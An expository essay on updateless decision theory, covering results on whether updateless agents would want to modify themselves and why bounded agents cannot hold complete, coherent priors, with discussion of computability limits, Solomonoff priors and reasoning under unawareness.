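An agent that conditions before choosing has a motive to change itself. If it learned of the mugging before the toss, it would want to become an agent that pays. Defenders of updateless choice had long assumed that their agent would have no such motive, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof. They took up the question because of AI safety, where designers want a system's safeguards to survive any changes it could make to itself. They describe their 2025 results as mathematical sketches.

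In Demski and colleagues' model, a self-modifying action fixes how the agent will respond to some other observation. Each such action has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. Any policy that includes self-modification has an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. Replacing each self-modifying action with its harmless counterpart, and adding the responses it would have forced to the policy, gives the effective policy. They assume that this procedure always leads to one definite result, which rules out endless loops and conflicting modifications.

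They then assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. A fair environment may penalise an agent for walking east, since the agent could have walked another way, but not for the programming language its code is written in. They need some assumption of this kind because an environment could otherwise punish every agent that did not modify itself.

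UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof compares any policy M that includes self-modification with its effective policy N. N contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy. M and N therefore have the same effective policy and, by fairness, the same expected utility. In the mugging, for example, rewiring yourself to pay and simply paying are both worth $45, provided the rewiring is free. The agent might still modify itself out of indifference.

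Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying. An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision when making an earlier one. Real agents can't work out everything in advance, so they must do some of their thinking when a situation arises. A useful theorem should therefore cover an agent that trusts its later decisions without being able to predict them.

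UDT 1.0 is closer to this, but in the button example it can have a good reason to modify itself. An agent that expects to press red twice would do better to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. Demski and colleagues therefore add a coordination assumption that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy, taken singly, must also look at least as good to the agent as the action it would have taken. This excludes the pessimistic agent, which sees green as worse at each press even though pressing green twice is the better policy.

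Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did after some observation. By fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one. By coordination, the effective policy's action after that observation must then look at least as good as the self-modifying one. But that action involves no self-modification, which is a contradiction. Demski and colleagues object to their own proof on the grounds that the agent trusts itself only because they assumed its decisions were well coordinated.

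A more detailed theorem covers an agent that reasons about its own procedure. It assumes that each self-modification changes only one other response, and that forcing a response is worth exactly as much as already being disposed to give it. The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what UDT 1.0 will recommend. It also expects its separate choices to match the best joint choice. Under these assumptions, forcing a later response is worth no more than leaving it to UDT 1.0, because the agent already expects UDT 1.0 to choose the best one.

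The agent must also value "whatever action turns out to be best" at least as highly as it would value the best action if it knew which one that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They consider the assumption a weakness, and researchers have since tried to relax the theorem's requirement that the agent know so completely what follows from its beliefs.

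### Earlier and later decisions

Before these theorems appeared, a reader of a 2024 essay by Demski had argued that updateless agents probably would want to modify themselves. An agent's decisions today and tomorrow are different events, and its prior may connect them with different facts. Suppose that, according to the prior, paying $10 tomorrow would be strong evidence that a distant stranger will send the agent $100, but committing today to either action would be no evidence about the stranger. Without a commitment, the agent would pay tomorrow. But today it sees no way to influence the stranger, so it would rather bind itself to refuse and save the $10.

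Demski replied that every result of this kind depends on assumptions, and the useful question is when an agent would leave itself unchanged. His theory could exclude the counterexample by assuming that a later action has the same correlations as an earlier decision to enforce that action. He admitted this was a big assumption, but thought it was the kind one should expect to need. If an environment responds only to an agent's policy, it should not matter whether the agent chooses an action early or late.

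The critic agreed that the assumption would defeat the counterexample but doubted that it usually holds. He imagined a human deciding how to program an early AI system, and the vastly more capable system that grows out of it making the same decision a thousand years later. The human's decision would presumably correlate mostly with those of other humans and evolved species, while the machine's would correlate mostly with those of other superintelligent machines. If an updateless agent in such a case chose a sensible successor, even one unlike itself, Demski was willing to count that as a success, though he would prefer a more general theory.

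The 2025 theorems do not answer this objection, because their fairness assumptions exclude the cases it describes. In the example of the stranger, binding oneself to refuse and simply refusing lead to the same outward behaviour but have different expected utilities. The theorems do show that an agent has no reason to abandon updateless choice when the world responds only to what the agent does and the agent's decisions are well coordinated.

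### What the case for the prior presupposes

Counterfactual mugging makes the prior look easy to use, because the puzzle supplies the coin, the payments and the predictor. Outside the puzzle, choosing by the prior makes four demands on the agent:

- It needs a prior that covers everything relevant, including possibilities that its observations have since ruled out.
- That prior must be coherent.
- The agent must be able to work out the expected utility of every policy it might follow.
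- It must go on endorsing the prior after it has learned more.

The need for coverage became clear in the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, where a reader introduced No-mega, a being as reliable as Omega that rewards only people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the reward is $100 and the agent will meet one of the two beings, with probability p that it is No-mega. Paying Omega is worth 45(1 − p) dollars ex ante, and refusing is worth 100p. Another reader, using the same ratio of payments, calculated that paying is the better policy only if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. An updateless agent can't ignore No-mega just because it has met Omega, so it needs a prior probability for meeting each of them. It also needs prior probabilities for other beings, since it is easy to invent more with different rules.

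Incoherent credences can leave the agent without a definite recommendation. Suppose its credence in heads is 0.95 and its credence in tails is 0.3. If it relies on the credence in tails and gives heads the remaining 0.7, the paying policy is worth $23, so it should pay. If it relies on the credence in heads and gives tails the remaining 0.05, the same policy is worth −$4.50, so it should refuse.

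Evaluating every policy soon becomes impossible. An agent that watches ten coin tosses may see any of 1,024 sequences. If it can choose between two acts after each sequence, it has 2 to the power of 1,024 policies to compare, a number with 309 digits. UDT 1.0 doesn't evaluate every policy, but it still needs probabilities for the agent's other responses and for what follows from each action. Dai recognised that no agent knows all the logical consequences of its choices. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he assumed a "mathematical intuition" that would supply the missing probabilities, and he left how it would work as an open problem.

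Suppose the agent thinks again after heads and no longer endorses its starting credence of 0.5. It now believes it should have started at 0.95, given what it knew before the toss. The paying policy has a negative value under that prior, but an agent following either version of UDT still uses the old prior and pays. The theorems about self-modification don't help, because every expected utility in them is also calculated from a single prior, and an agent with a bad prior can be sure by that prior that it has no reason to change.

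Demski concedes that a decision problem does not specify which prior to use. For each problem of a suitable kind, some updateless procedure does best, but no single procedure does best on all of them, because the right prior differs from problem to problem. He thinks needing a prior is a minor drawback if one's model of an agent already includes one, as Bayesian models often do.

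## Why a bounded agent cannot have a complete and coherent prior

Both uses of a fixed prior, for beliefs and for plans, require it to be complete and coherent. Such a prior contains the answer to every mathematical question that its axioms settle, and no computer program can calculate one for ordinary arithmetic. A program can calculate one for smaller domains, but this can still require more computation than any real agent could carry out.

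### Logical omniscience

Suppose someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. *Bounded Rationality* uses this example to show how far people are from the Bayesian ideal. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple facts you are sure of, so a coherent agent would be sure of it too and would collect the money, but most people would not.

A coherent agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it believes. This follows because if A implies B, the agent's credence in B can't be lower than its credence in A. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A coherent agent must be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2 if the claim is true, and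 must give it zero credence if it is false. A credence of 0.1 is incoherent in either case, though it might be sensible for someone who has not calculated the digit.

The betting argument for coherence does not allow for this kind of ignorance. Suppose the digit is a 7 and a bookie has worked it out. He can pay the agent $0.10 for a ticket that returns $1 if the digit is a 7, and is sure to gain $0.90. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits Ellery Eells with the observation that a bookie needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks. An agent can therefore avoid every such Dutch book only if it is logically omniscient.

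The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a credence that can change through thought alone. For example, a chess player may study a position for ten minutes and raise her credence from 0.5 to 0.9 that White can force a win, although she has seen nothing new on the board. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that, from the opening position, either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. Two coherent players would already know which, and could agree on the result before the first move.

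The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another weaker requirement in 1967. Roughly, an agent's credences need to respect an implication only once the agent has established it. This allows for ignorance, but it doesn't determine what the agent should believe before it finds a proof. An agent could give a credence of 0.9 to an uncalculated digit being a 7, for no reason, and still meet the requirement.

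Conditioning can sometimes imitate the way thinking changes a credence. In the discussion of Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), David Corfield imagines that you have derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. If you set the height to zero, the shape flattens into a ring, whose area you already know. Your credence that the formula is right is 0.5, and your credence that it is wrong but still gives the right area for the ring is 0.1. When you find that it does give the right area, conditioning raises your credence in the formula to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

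This is a reasonable way to think, but the prior behind it is incoherent. Mathematics alone determines whether the formula is correct, so a coherent agent would have started with a credence of 1 or 0. The Dutch book argument for conditioning assumes coherent credences, so it can't justify conditioning here.

### The proof for arithmetic

No program can have complete and coherent credences about arithmetic, however much time and memory it has. A faster computer can prove more theorems in a day, but it still cannot be logically omniscient.

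Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, with addition and multiplication. A sentence is *provable* if it follows from the axioms and *refutable* if its negation does. Gödel showed that if the axioms are consistent, some sentences are neither. A coherent credence function P that gives the axioms probability 1 must give 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one. It may give the other sentences intermediate values, provided that all the values are jointly coherent.

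Suppose a program could calculate P(S) for any sentence S, to whatever accuracy one asked for. We could then use it to sort sentences:

1. Calculate P(S) to within 1/4.
2. Answer "yes" if the result is above 1/2, and "no" otherwise.

If S is provable, P(S) is 1, so the calculated value is at least 3/4 and the answer is "yes". If S is refutable, the calculated value is at most 1/4 and the answer is "no". Any other sentence may get either answer. This sorter always finishes and never gives the same answer for a provable sentence and a refutable one.

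But no such sorter can exist. In logicians' terms, the provable and refutable sentences are *computably inseparable*, a result that Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, credits to Raymond Smullyan's work of 1958. One proof uses the sorter to build a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the code of any program and uses Gödel's methods to form an arithmetical sentence meaning "this program, run on its own code, outputs yes". It then gives the sentence to the sorter and outputs the opposite answer.

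Now run Contrary on its own code. The sorter always finishes, so Contrary must output something:

- If Contrary outputs "yes", a record of its calculation supplies a proof of the sentence. The sorter must then have answered "yes", so Contrary should have output "no".
- If Contrary outputs "no", the record supplies a disproof. The sorter must then have answered "no", so Contrary should have output "yes".

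Both cases are contradictory, so the sorter is impossible, and so is the program for P.

The proof needs inseparability because it is not enough to know that no program can decide which sentences are provable. P may give probability 1 to some unprovable sentences, so a program for P would not have to decide provability. Inseparability also rules out a program that sorts every sentence into "yes" or "no", with all provable sentences under "yes" and all refutable ones under "no", even if it may put the sentences the axioms leave open under either. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (Cheng, 2022) describes a stronger version of the result. Suppose a program lists sentences under "yes" and "no", with every provable sentence under "yes", every refutable one under "no", and none under both. A single procedure can take any such program and find a sentence that the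 program will never list.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, reach the same conclusion about P by another route. If a program could calculate P, it could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and mark each one true or false so that the marks made so far have a positive joint probability under P. At least one of the two marks always works. The result would be a consistent set of sentences that settles every question in arithmetic, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program can generate such a set.

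The agent can't avoid this result by doubting the axioms. *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) notes that inseparability holds even for a much weaker theory of arithmetic called R, and a short finite list of axioms proves everything that R does. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in the conjunction of those axioms. If a program could calculate the agent's credences, it could also calculate the agent's credence in any sentence conditional on the axioms, by dividing the credence in the sentence and the axioms together by 0.9. These conditional credences would be coherent and would give the axioms probability 1, which the proof rules out. The same argument works for any credence above zero. An agent whose credences a program can calculate could therefore be coherent over all these sentences only if it were certain that at least one of these elementary axioms is false.

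Weaker languages can avoid the problem. Imamura gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. An algorithm can decide whether each sentence in it is true, so a program can give every truth a credence of 1 and every falsehood a credence of 0.

### Coherent priors that exist only in the limit

Coherent credence functions for Peano arithmetic exist mathematically. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that each one corresponds to a weighted mixture of consistent ways to assign true or false to every sentence. But Hilary Putnam had already asked for an inductive logic whose language was rich enough for science and whose probabilities a learning machine could use, as Mercier and colleagues explain.

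Gaifman and Marc Snir took up this project in 1982 and required more than coherence with the axioms. In their framework, every truth about the whole numbers has probability 1, even if no proof of it exists. The probability that some number has a property must also equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Such a function is impossible to calculate, and no formula of arithmetic can even define it. A formula that did would also pick out the true sentences as those with probability 1, and Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula can do that.

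Gaifman and Snir knew of this difficulty. They proposed calling a function definable if an arithmetical formula defines its values on simple empirical statements, which determine all its other values. Mercier and colleagues object that this definition leaves out the mathematical claims that were the reason for using a rich language.

A less demanding approach requires certainty only about what the axioms prove. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), imagines building a theory by choosing sentences at random and discarding any that contradict those already chosen. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it eventually enters the theory. If the chosen sentences are consistent, a provable sentence never contradicts them, so it enters with probability 1.

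No program can carry out this process exactly, because there is no general test for whether a set of sentences is consistent. But a program can search for contradictions for a limited time, remove the latest sentence if it finds one, and repeat the construction with longer and longer searches. The proportion of attempts in which a given sentence enters the theory then approaches the sentence's prior probability. But according to *Logical Induction*, Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that a prior proposed by Marcus Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation.

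Approaching a coherent prior is much less useful than having one. The program's estimate for a sentence might stay near 0.2 for a million attempts, then move towards 1 once longer searches find a contradiction in the sentence's negation. Mercier and colleagues point out that one generally cannot tell, at any stage, how far an estimate is from its limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Conditional credences have the same problem, because each is the ratio of two such limits. Many statistical methods are also exact only in the limit, but statisticians often know how quickly the error shrinks as the data accumulate.

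*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a coherent distribution as the state of knowledge that a reasoner might reach if it could think forever. The paper objects that an approximation could give a theorem any credence until it found the proof and still be coherent in the limit. Later work on logical inductors requires more sensible credences along the way, but these too become coherent only in the limit. A fixed prior has to be available when the agent forms a belief or chooses a plan, after only a finite amount of thinking.

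### Finite domains

An agent could avoid these theorems by considering only a finite list of propositions whose logical relations are simple. Forty logically independent propositions have 2^40 possible combinations of truth values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a complete prior includes a credence for each combination. At eight bytes each, these credences would fill almost nine terabytes, and every further proposition would double the total. With 300 propositions, the combinations outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

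The agent could store fewer credences, but it would then need to know whether those it had were coherent. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal will each vote yes or no. For each pair, the agent has a credence of 0.8 that the two will vote differently. Any two of these credences are compatible, so an agent that compared its credences two at a time would never find an error. But all three together are incoherent, because there are only two ways to vote and so at most two of the three pairs can differ. Coherent credences therefore can't add up to more than 2, and these add up to 2.4.

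In 1988, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, because a quick method for solving it could be used to solve all the others quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

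Checking coherence is this hard because it includes the problem of deciding whether any combination of truth values makes a logical formula true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. One can coherently give a formula a credence of 1 if, and only if, such a combination exists. A proof of coherence is easier to check than to find. If n credences are coherent, some weighted mixture of at most n + 1 combinations produces them, so one can verify their coherence from a short list.

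An agent can store and check less by building its prior as a Bayesian network, which specifies how each proposition depends directly on a few others. *Bounded Rationality* gives an example with three propositions: it is warm, a window is open, and there are people on the street. Warm weather makes the other two more likely, but once the agent knows the weather, learning that a window is open doesn't change its probability that there are people on the street. The whole prior then takes five numbers instead of seven. The saving is far larger with more propositions. If each of forty propositions depends directly on at most three others, 320 numbers are enough, and the resulting prior is automatically coherent.

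But the agent must still work out what its prior implies. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that this task, called inference, is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A network can represent a series of fair coin tosses and a propositional formula whose variables are the results. The formula has a probability above zero exactly when some sequence of results makes it true. An agent that could always calculate this probability could therefore determine whether any such formula can be made true, which is an NP-complete problem. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby later proved that guaranteeing even a rough approximation is NP-hard in general.

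These results concern the hardest cases, and well-structured ones can be much easier. If each proposition in a network depends directly on at most one other, known algorithms can do the calculation quickly, even for thousands of propositions. The coin agent has no difficulty either. The results also rule out a quick general method only if NP-complete problems have no quick solution, as is widely believed. They therefore don't show that an agent can't have a complete and coherent prior for a particular finite problem.

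Choosing a convenient structure also has a drawback, because the agent's simplifying assumptions become part of its prior. Suppose the agent is certain that, once it knows the weather, whether a window is open is unrelated to what is happening in the street. In fact, people open their windows to watch parades. Conditioning will never lead the agent to believe in this connection, however many parades it sees, because its prior gives the connection zero credence.

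### Coherent credences with gaps

An agent may be able to keep its credences coherent by assigning them to fewer propositions. De Finetti accepted such gaps and proved that coherent credences about some propositions can always be extended to another proposition without changing the existing ones. The permitted values for the new credence form an interval, which may contain only one number.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.7 in B, but hasn't assigned a credence to their conjunction. If its credence in the conjunction is x, then its credence must be 0.6 − x in A without B, 0.7 − x in B without A, and x − 0.3 in neither. None of these can be negative, so x can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6.

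| A and B | A only | B only | Neither | B given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |

The agent's two credences are coherent, but they don't determine how it should respond to evidence. If it learns A, its credence in B might fall from 0.7 to 0.5, stay the same or rise to 1, depending on what credence it assigns to A and B both being true. Lacking that credence can also prevent it from choosing a plan. A ticket that costs $0.45 and pays $1 if A and B are both true has an ex ante value somewhere between −$0.15 and +$0.15, so the agent can't tell whether buying it is better than doing nothing.

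If the agent waits to fill the gap until it needs to, and by then has learned A, it can adopt any credence in B from 0.5 to 1 and describe this as conditioning on a prior that agrees with all its earlier credences. Its earlier credences then only weakly limit its later ones, which a fixed prior was supposed to determine.

De Finetti's result also applies to arithmetic. An agent that starts certain of some consistent axioms can extend its credences one sentence at a time, and in principle this produces a complete and coherent prior. But the inseparability proof shows that no program can compute all the steps.

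A program also cannot leave gaps only where the axioms give no answer. Imamura considers systems that may answer "yes", "no" or "I do not know". Such a system could avoid all mistakes by never giving a definite answer. But suppose it always finished, answered correctly about every provable or refutable sentence, and answered "I do not know" about the rest. Counting each "I do not know" as a "no" would then give a program that always separates provable sentences from refutable ones, which is impossible. A program that searches for proofs will eventually settle every provable or refutable sentence, but it will run forever on the others, and someone waiting for an answer can't always tell whether one is coming.

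### Universal priors

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general-purpose prior for predicting sequences of observations. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that a universal computer, one that can run any program, will produce output beginning with that sequence when fed random bits. Each additional bit in a program halves the chance of producing that program at random, so sequences with short programs receive more weight. *Logical Induction* describes this prior as attractive because it gives every computable sequence a positive probability and predicts as well as any computable method, apart from a limited amount of extra error.

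No program can calculate Solomonoff's prior. Running more programs for longer finds more whose output begins with a given sequence, so an estimate of the sequence's probability can only rise. But some of the remaining programs may produce the sequence much later and others never will, and there is no general method for telling them apart.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses the further problem that the prior depends on the choice of universal computer. If the shortest program for a sequence is ten bits longer on one machine than on another, its weight is 1,024 times smaller. One reply is that different Solomonoff priors converge as the data accumulate. This partly helps an agent that conditions before it chooses, but not an updateless agent, which keeps judging its policies by the prior it started with.

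Solomonoff's prior doesn't solve the problem of logical omniscience either. Demski considers numbering all logical sentences and letting the nth bit of a sequence record whether the nth sentence is true. Because Solomonoff's prior doesn't depend on what the bits mean, it would still give some probability to a sentence's negation even after conditioning on the sentence being true.

Putnam argued, against Carnap's inductive logic, that no prior a program can calculate could learn every computable pattern. For any computable prior over an endless series of coin tosses, we can construct a computable series whose pattern the prior fails to learn. Before each toss, we calculate the probability that the prior gives to heads after the results so far. If it is above 1/2, we make the next result tails, and otherwise we make it heads.

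The prior never gives the next result in the series a probability above 1/2. It gives the first 20 results together a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576, and each further toss at least halves this. An agent that uses the prior will never learn to predict the series, although a simple program can generate it by running the prior's calculations. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's prior, because no program could do the calculations needed to construct the series.

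Someone who noticed the pattern could add it to the prior as a new hypothesis with weight 0.01. Conditioning on 20 tosses would then raise their credence in it above 0.999. But the amended prior is also computable, so the same construction yields another series that an agent using it can't learn. An agent that must keep its original prior can't add even the first hypothesis.

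## Possibilities the agent has never considered

Given a computable prior, Putnam's construction produces a pattern that an agent with that prior will never learn. Bounded agents also miss much simpler possibilities because they never think of them. The coin agent has credences in two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it is double-headed. Suppose it has never imagined a weighted coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Its prior is coherent and covers everything the agent can formulate, but it doesn't include the weighted coin.

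### Unawareness and zero credence

Economists call it unawareness when an agent has never considered a possibility. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) follows Burkhard Schipper in distinguishing unawareness from a lack of information about which possibility is true.

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, gives the example of a planner choosing where to build a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner may not think of tsunamis, or may think of them without distinguishing the directions they could come from. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, calls it "expansion" when an agent discovers a possibility outside those it had considered, and "refinement" when it divides an old possibility into finer ones.

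An agent that gives the weighted coin zero credence has considered it and ruled it out, so by the betting rule it would give away a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is weighted. An agent that has never considered the weighted coin has no price for the ticket. A small positive credence is more useful than zero credence or no credence, because evidence can raise it. If the agent had given the weighted coin a credence of 0.001 and split the rest evenly between the other two possibilities, seeing 18 heads in 20 tosses would have raised that credence to about 0.76.

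The unaware agent sees the same tosses but instead becomes certain that the coin is fair after the first tails, which rules out the double-headed coin, its only other hypothesis. It will still be certain after another thousand tosses, even if 900 of them land heads. Conditioning never adds a possibility, and including the weighted coin in the prior with a credence of zero would not help, because conditioning can't raise a credence of zero.

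Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, describes two ways to picture an ideal Bayesian, neither of which allows for discovery. If the agent has a credence in every possible proposition, including theories nobody has conceived yet, nothing can be new to it. If it has credences only in the possibilities it knows, those credences already add up to 1, so any new possibility must start at zero. A nineteenth-century physicist of the second kind could never have come to believe general relativity, whatever the evidence.

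### A hypothesis for everything else

The agent could try to allow for possibilities it has not considered by including a hypothesis that means "none of the above", which the philosopher Abner Shimony called a catch-all. Suppose the coin agent gives 0.45 to the fair coin, 0.45 to the double-headed coin and 0.1 to "something else". It can now price a bet that the coin is neither fair nor double-headed.

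But to learn from the tosses, the agent must know how probable each hypothesis makes them. A fair coin produces any particular series of 20 results with a probability of about one in a million. "Something else" doesn't determine a probability for the series, because it covers coins that favour heads, coins that favour tails and coins that follow some pattern. If any toss lands tails, the agent's new credence in "something else" could be anything from zero to more than 0.99999, depending on the probability it assigns to the series under that hypothesis. The agent also has no basis for predicting the next toss if "something else" is true.

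The agent could define "something else" as a coin with an unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. That would give it definite predictions, but only by turning the catch-all into an ordinary hypothesis. A coin that alternates between heads and tails would then lie outside the prior, so the agent would need another catch-all.

In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed writing the catch-all's prior and its predictions as symbols without values. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, object that it is unclear what these symbols mean. If the prior has no definite value, it is not clear how much credence the agent can later move from the catch-all to new hypotheses. Romanovskiy prefers indefinite values to made-up numbers, but he rejects the arguments that an agent must always include a catch-all.

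### Small worlds

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory of expected utility became the standard one, recognised that nobody applies it to everything at once. People make decisions within a "small world", a simplified model that leaves most things out. An agent can have a complete and coherent prior over a small world, but it is hard to know whether the omissions affect the decision.

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give two conditions that together make a small world adequate, in the sense that the best choice within it is part of the best overall plan for a fully aware agent. They assume that the agent's credences about the matters it has considered agree with those of the fully aware agent. Let *a* be the utility that comes from those matters and *b* the utility that comes from everything it has overlooked. The condition on utility is that, for some constant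 k,

total utility = a + b + kab

where 1 + ka and 1 + kb are always positive. The condition on belief is that the considered and overlooked facts are probabilistically independent.

If k is zero, the utilities add, and the agent can maximise its own part without requiring its beliefs about the two parts to be independent. Otherwise, by the formula, 1 + k × total utility equals (1 + ka)(1 + kb). If the beliefs are independent, the agent can average the two factors separately. The overlooked matters then multiply the score of every option by the same positive number, so they don't change which option is best.

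Suppose a woman in Houston is deciding whether to insure her house. A flood has a probability of 0.1 and would cost her $20,000, while full cover costs $4,000. She rates outcomes by a harm score that starts at 1 and doubles with every $10,000 she loses, and she wants the lowest average score. Her preferences show constant absolute risk aversion, which Grant and Quiggin give as an example that meets their condition on utility. Without insurance, her average score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.30. With insurance it is about 1.32, so she declines.

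She has not thought about her job, which she also has a 0.1 chance of losing, at a cost of another $20,000.

| | House only | Job loss unrelated to floods | Job loss exactly when there is a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1.30 | 1.69 | 2.50 |
| Insurance | 1.32 | 1.72 | 1.72 |

If the risk to her job is unrelated to floods, she makes the right choice using her small world. But if a flood would also shut down her employer, she should buy the insurance, even though she has made no mistake about the house.

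Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". An agent can't directly check whether they hold, because it would have to compare the facts it has considered with facts it hasn't. It may have inductive grounds for suspecting that its model is incomplete, such as a history of surprises, but it can't use these to identify which of its decisions to distrust.

### Plans with missing entries

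An updateless agent's policy can only cover observations that the agent can describe. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) uses the example of Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back, losing some ships and reaching India. He could not have planned for discovering a new continent, so following his original plan would not have helped him when he found one.

An agent may also never have considered some actions. The coin agent's policy covers buying the ticket and declining it. If the dealer instead offers to test the coin's balance for five cents, the policy doesn't cover that offer. Dietrich shows that an agent's concepts can prevent it from representing an action. For example, an agent whose concepts leave out how a coin lands can't represent an action that would make it rich if the coin lands heads.

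The agent could add a default rule, such as "decline anything unfamiliar", so that it always has an instruction. But its prior would not support the choice of default, because comparing the expected utilities of different defaults requires prior probabilities for the unfamiliar situations and utilities for their outcomes, and the agent has neither. Pettigrew points out that an agent can be disposed to respond in a certain way to something it has never imagined. Such a disposition could give the agent a default it has never thought about, but would not make that default a good one.

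The discovery can also cast doubt on an entry already in the policy. The coin agent planned to buy the $0.60 ticket after heads. Suppose it now thinks of the weighted coin and decides that it should have started with a credence of 1/3 in each of the three coins. After one heads, its credence in the double-headed coin would then be 5/12, so the ticket would be worth only about $0.42. Under the written policy, the agent would still buy it. Under Macé, Clifton and Kollin's open-minded updatelessness, the agent would choose by the prior it should have had, which is not the prior it started with.

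Counterfactual mugging has the same gap if the agent had never conceived of a being that predicts choices. The $45 value of paying is an average over cases where Omega exists and the coin lands heads or tails. An agent whose prior covers neither case can't say that paying was best ex ante, only that it would have been best under a prior the agent never had.

### Keeping the old ratios

An agent that extends its prior needs a rule for revising its old credences. Karni and Vierø propose keeping the ratios between them. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, then thinks of C and gives it 0.2. It multiplies each old credence by 0.8, which leaves 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B, so A is still one and a half times as likely as B.

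Reverse Bayesianism is so called because the step reverses Bayesian conditioning. If the agent later learns that C is false, it divides 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 and recovers its original credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

Once the agent takes C seriously, it has to change its credences. If it kept credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, it would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if A is true and $0.40 for one worth $1 if B is true. It would break even if A or B were true and lose the whole dollar if C were. As Pettigrew notes, this is weaker than a Dutch book because the loss is possible rather than guaranteed, but the agent has no chance of a compensating gain.

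Karni and Vierø derive their rule from axioms about preferences. They build the possible states of the world from the available acts and consequences, so each state specifies what every act would lead to. Two acts and two consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. An agent can also discover a new link between an act and a consequence it already knew. French doctors in Panama, for example, stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. Valenzuela-Stookey extended the theory to discoveries that also rule out states the agent had thought possible.

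The crucial axioms require the agent's preferences, conditional on its original state of awareness, to stay the same when its awareness grows. An agent that accepts them must keep its old ratios but can still choose its credence in C. Chakravarty and colleagues show how also assuming independence between acts can determine more of the new prior.

Suppose a planner thinks that importing gas has a 0.3 chance of causing an accident and that fracking can't cause one. She then learns that fracking has a 0.2 chance of causing an accident. If she keeps the old ratios, she assigns 0.56 to no accident from either method and 0.24 to an accident from importing alone. If the two risks are independent, she can divide the remaining 0.2 in the same proportions, assigning 0.14 to an accident from fracking alone and 0.06 to accidents from both. Chakravarty and colleagues acknowledge that independence often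 fails. For example, the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is.

### Discoveries that change the comparison

In Anna Mahtani's counterexample, as Pettigrew presents it, you are alone in the kitchen of your friend Bob's flat when you hear someone singing in the shower. You know that Bob is a tenant and that there is one landlord, so you assign a credence of 1/2 to the singer being the landlord, 1/2 to the singer being Bob and 1/2 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that Bob may share the flat with another tenant.

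If you keep the ratios between all three credences, your credence in "Bob" must still equal your credence in "a tenant". The other tenant then gets a credence of zero, even though you have just realised he might be the singer. A natural response is to give each of the three people a credence of 1/3, which makes a tenant twice as likely as the landlord.

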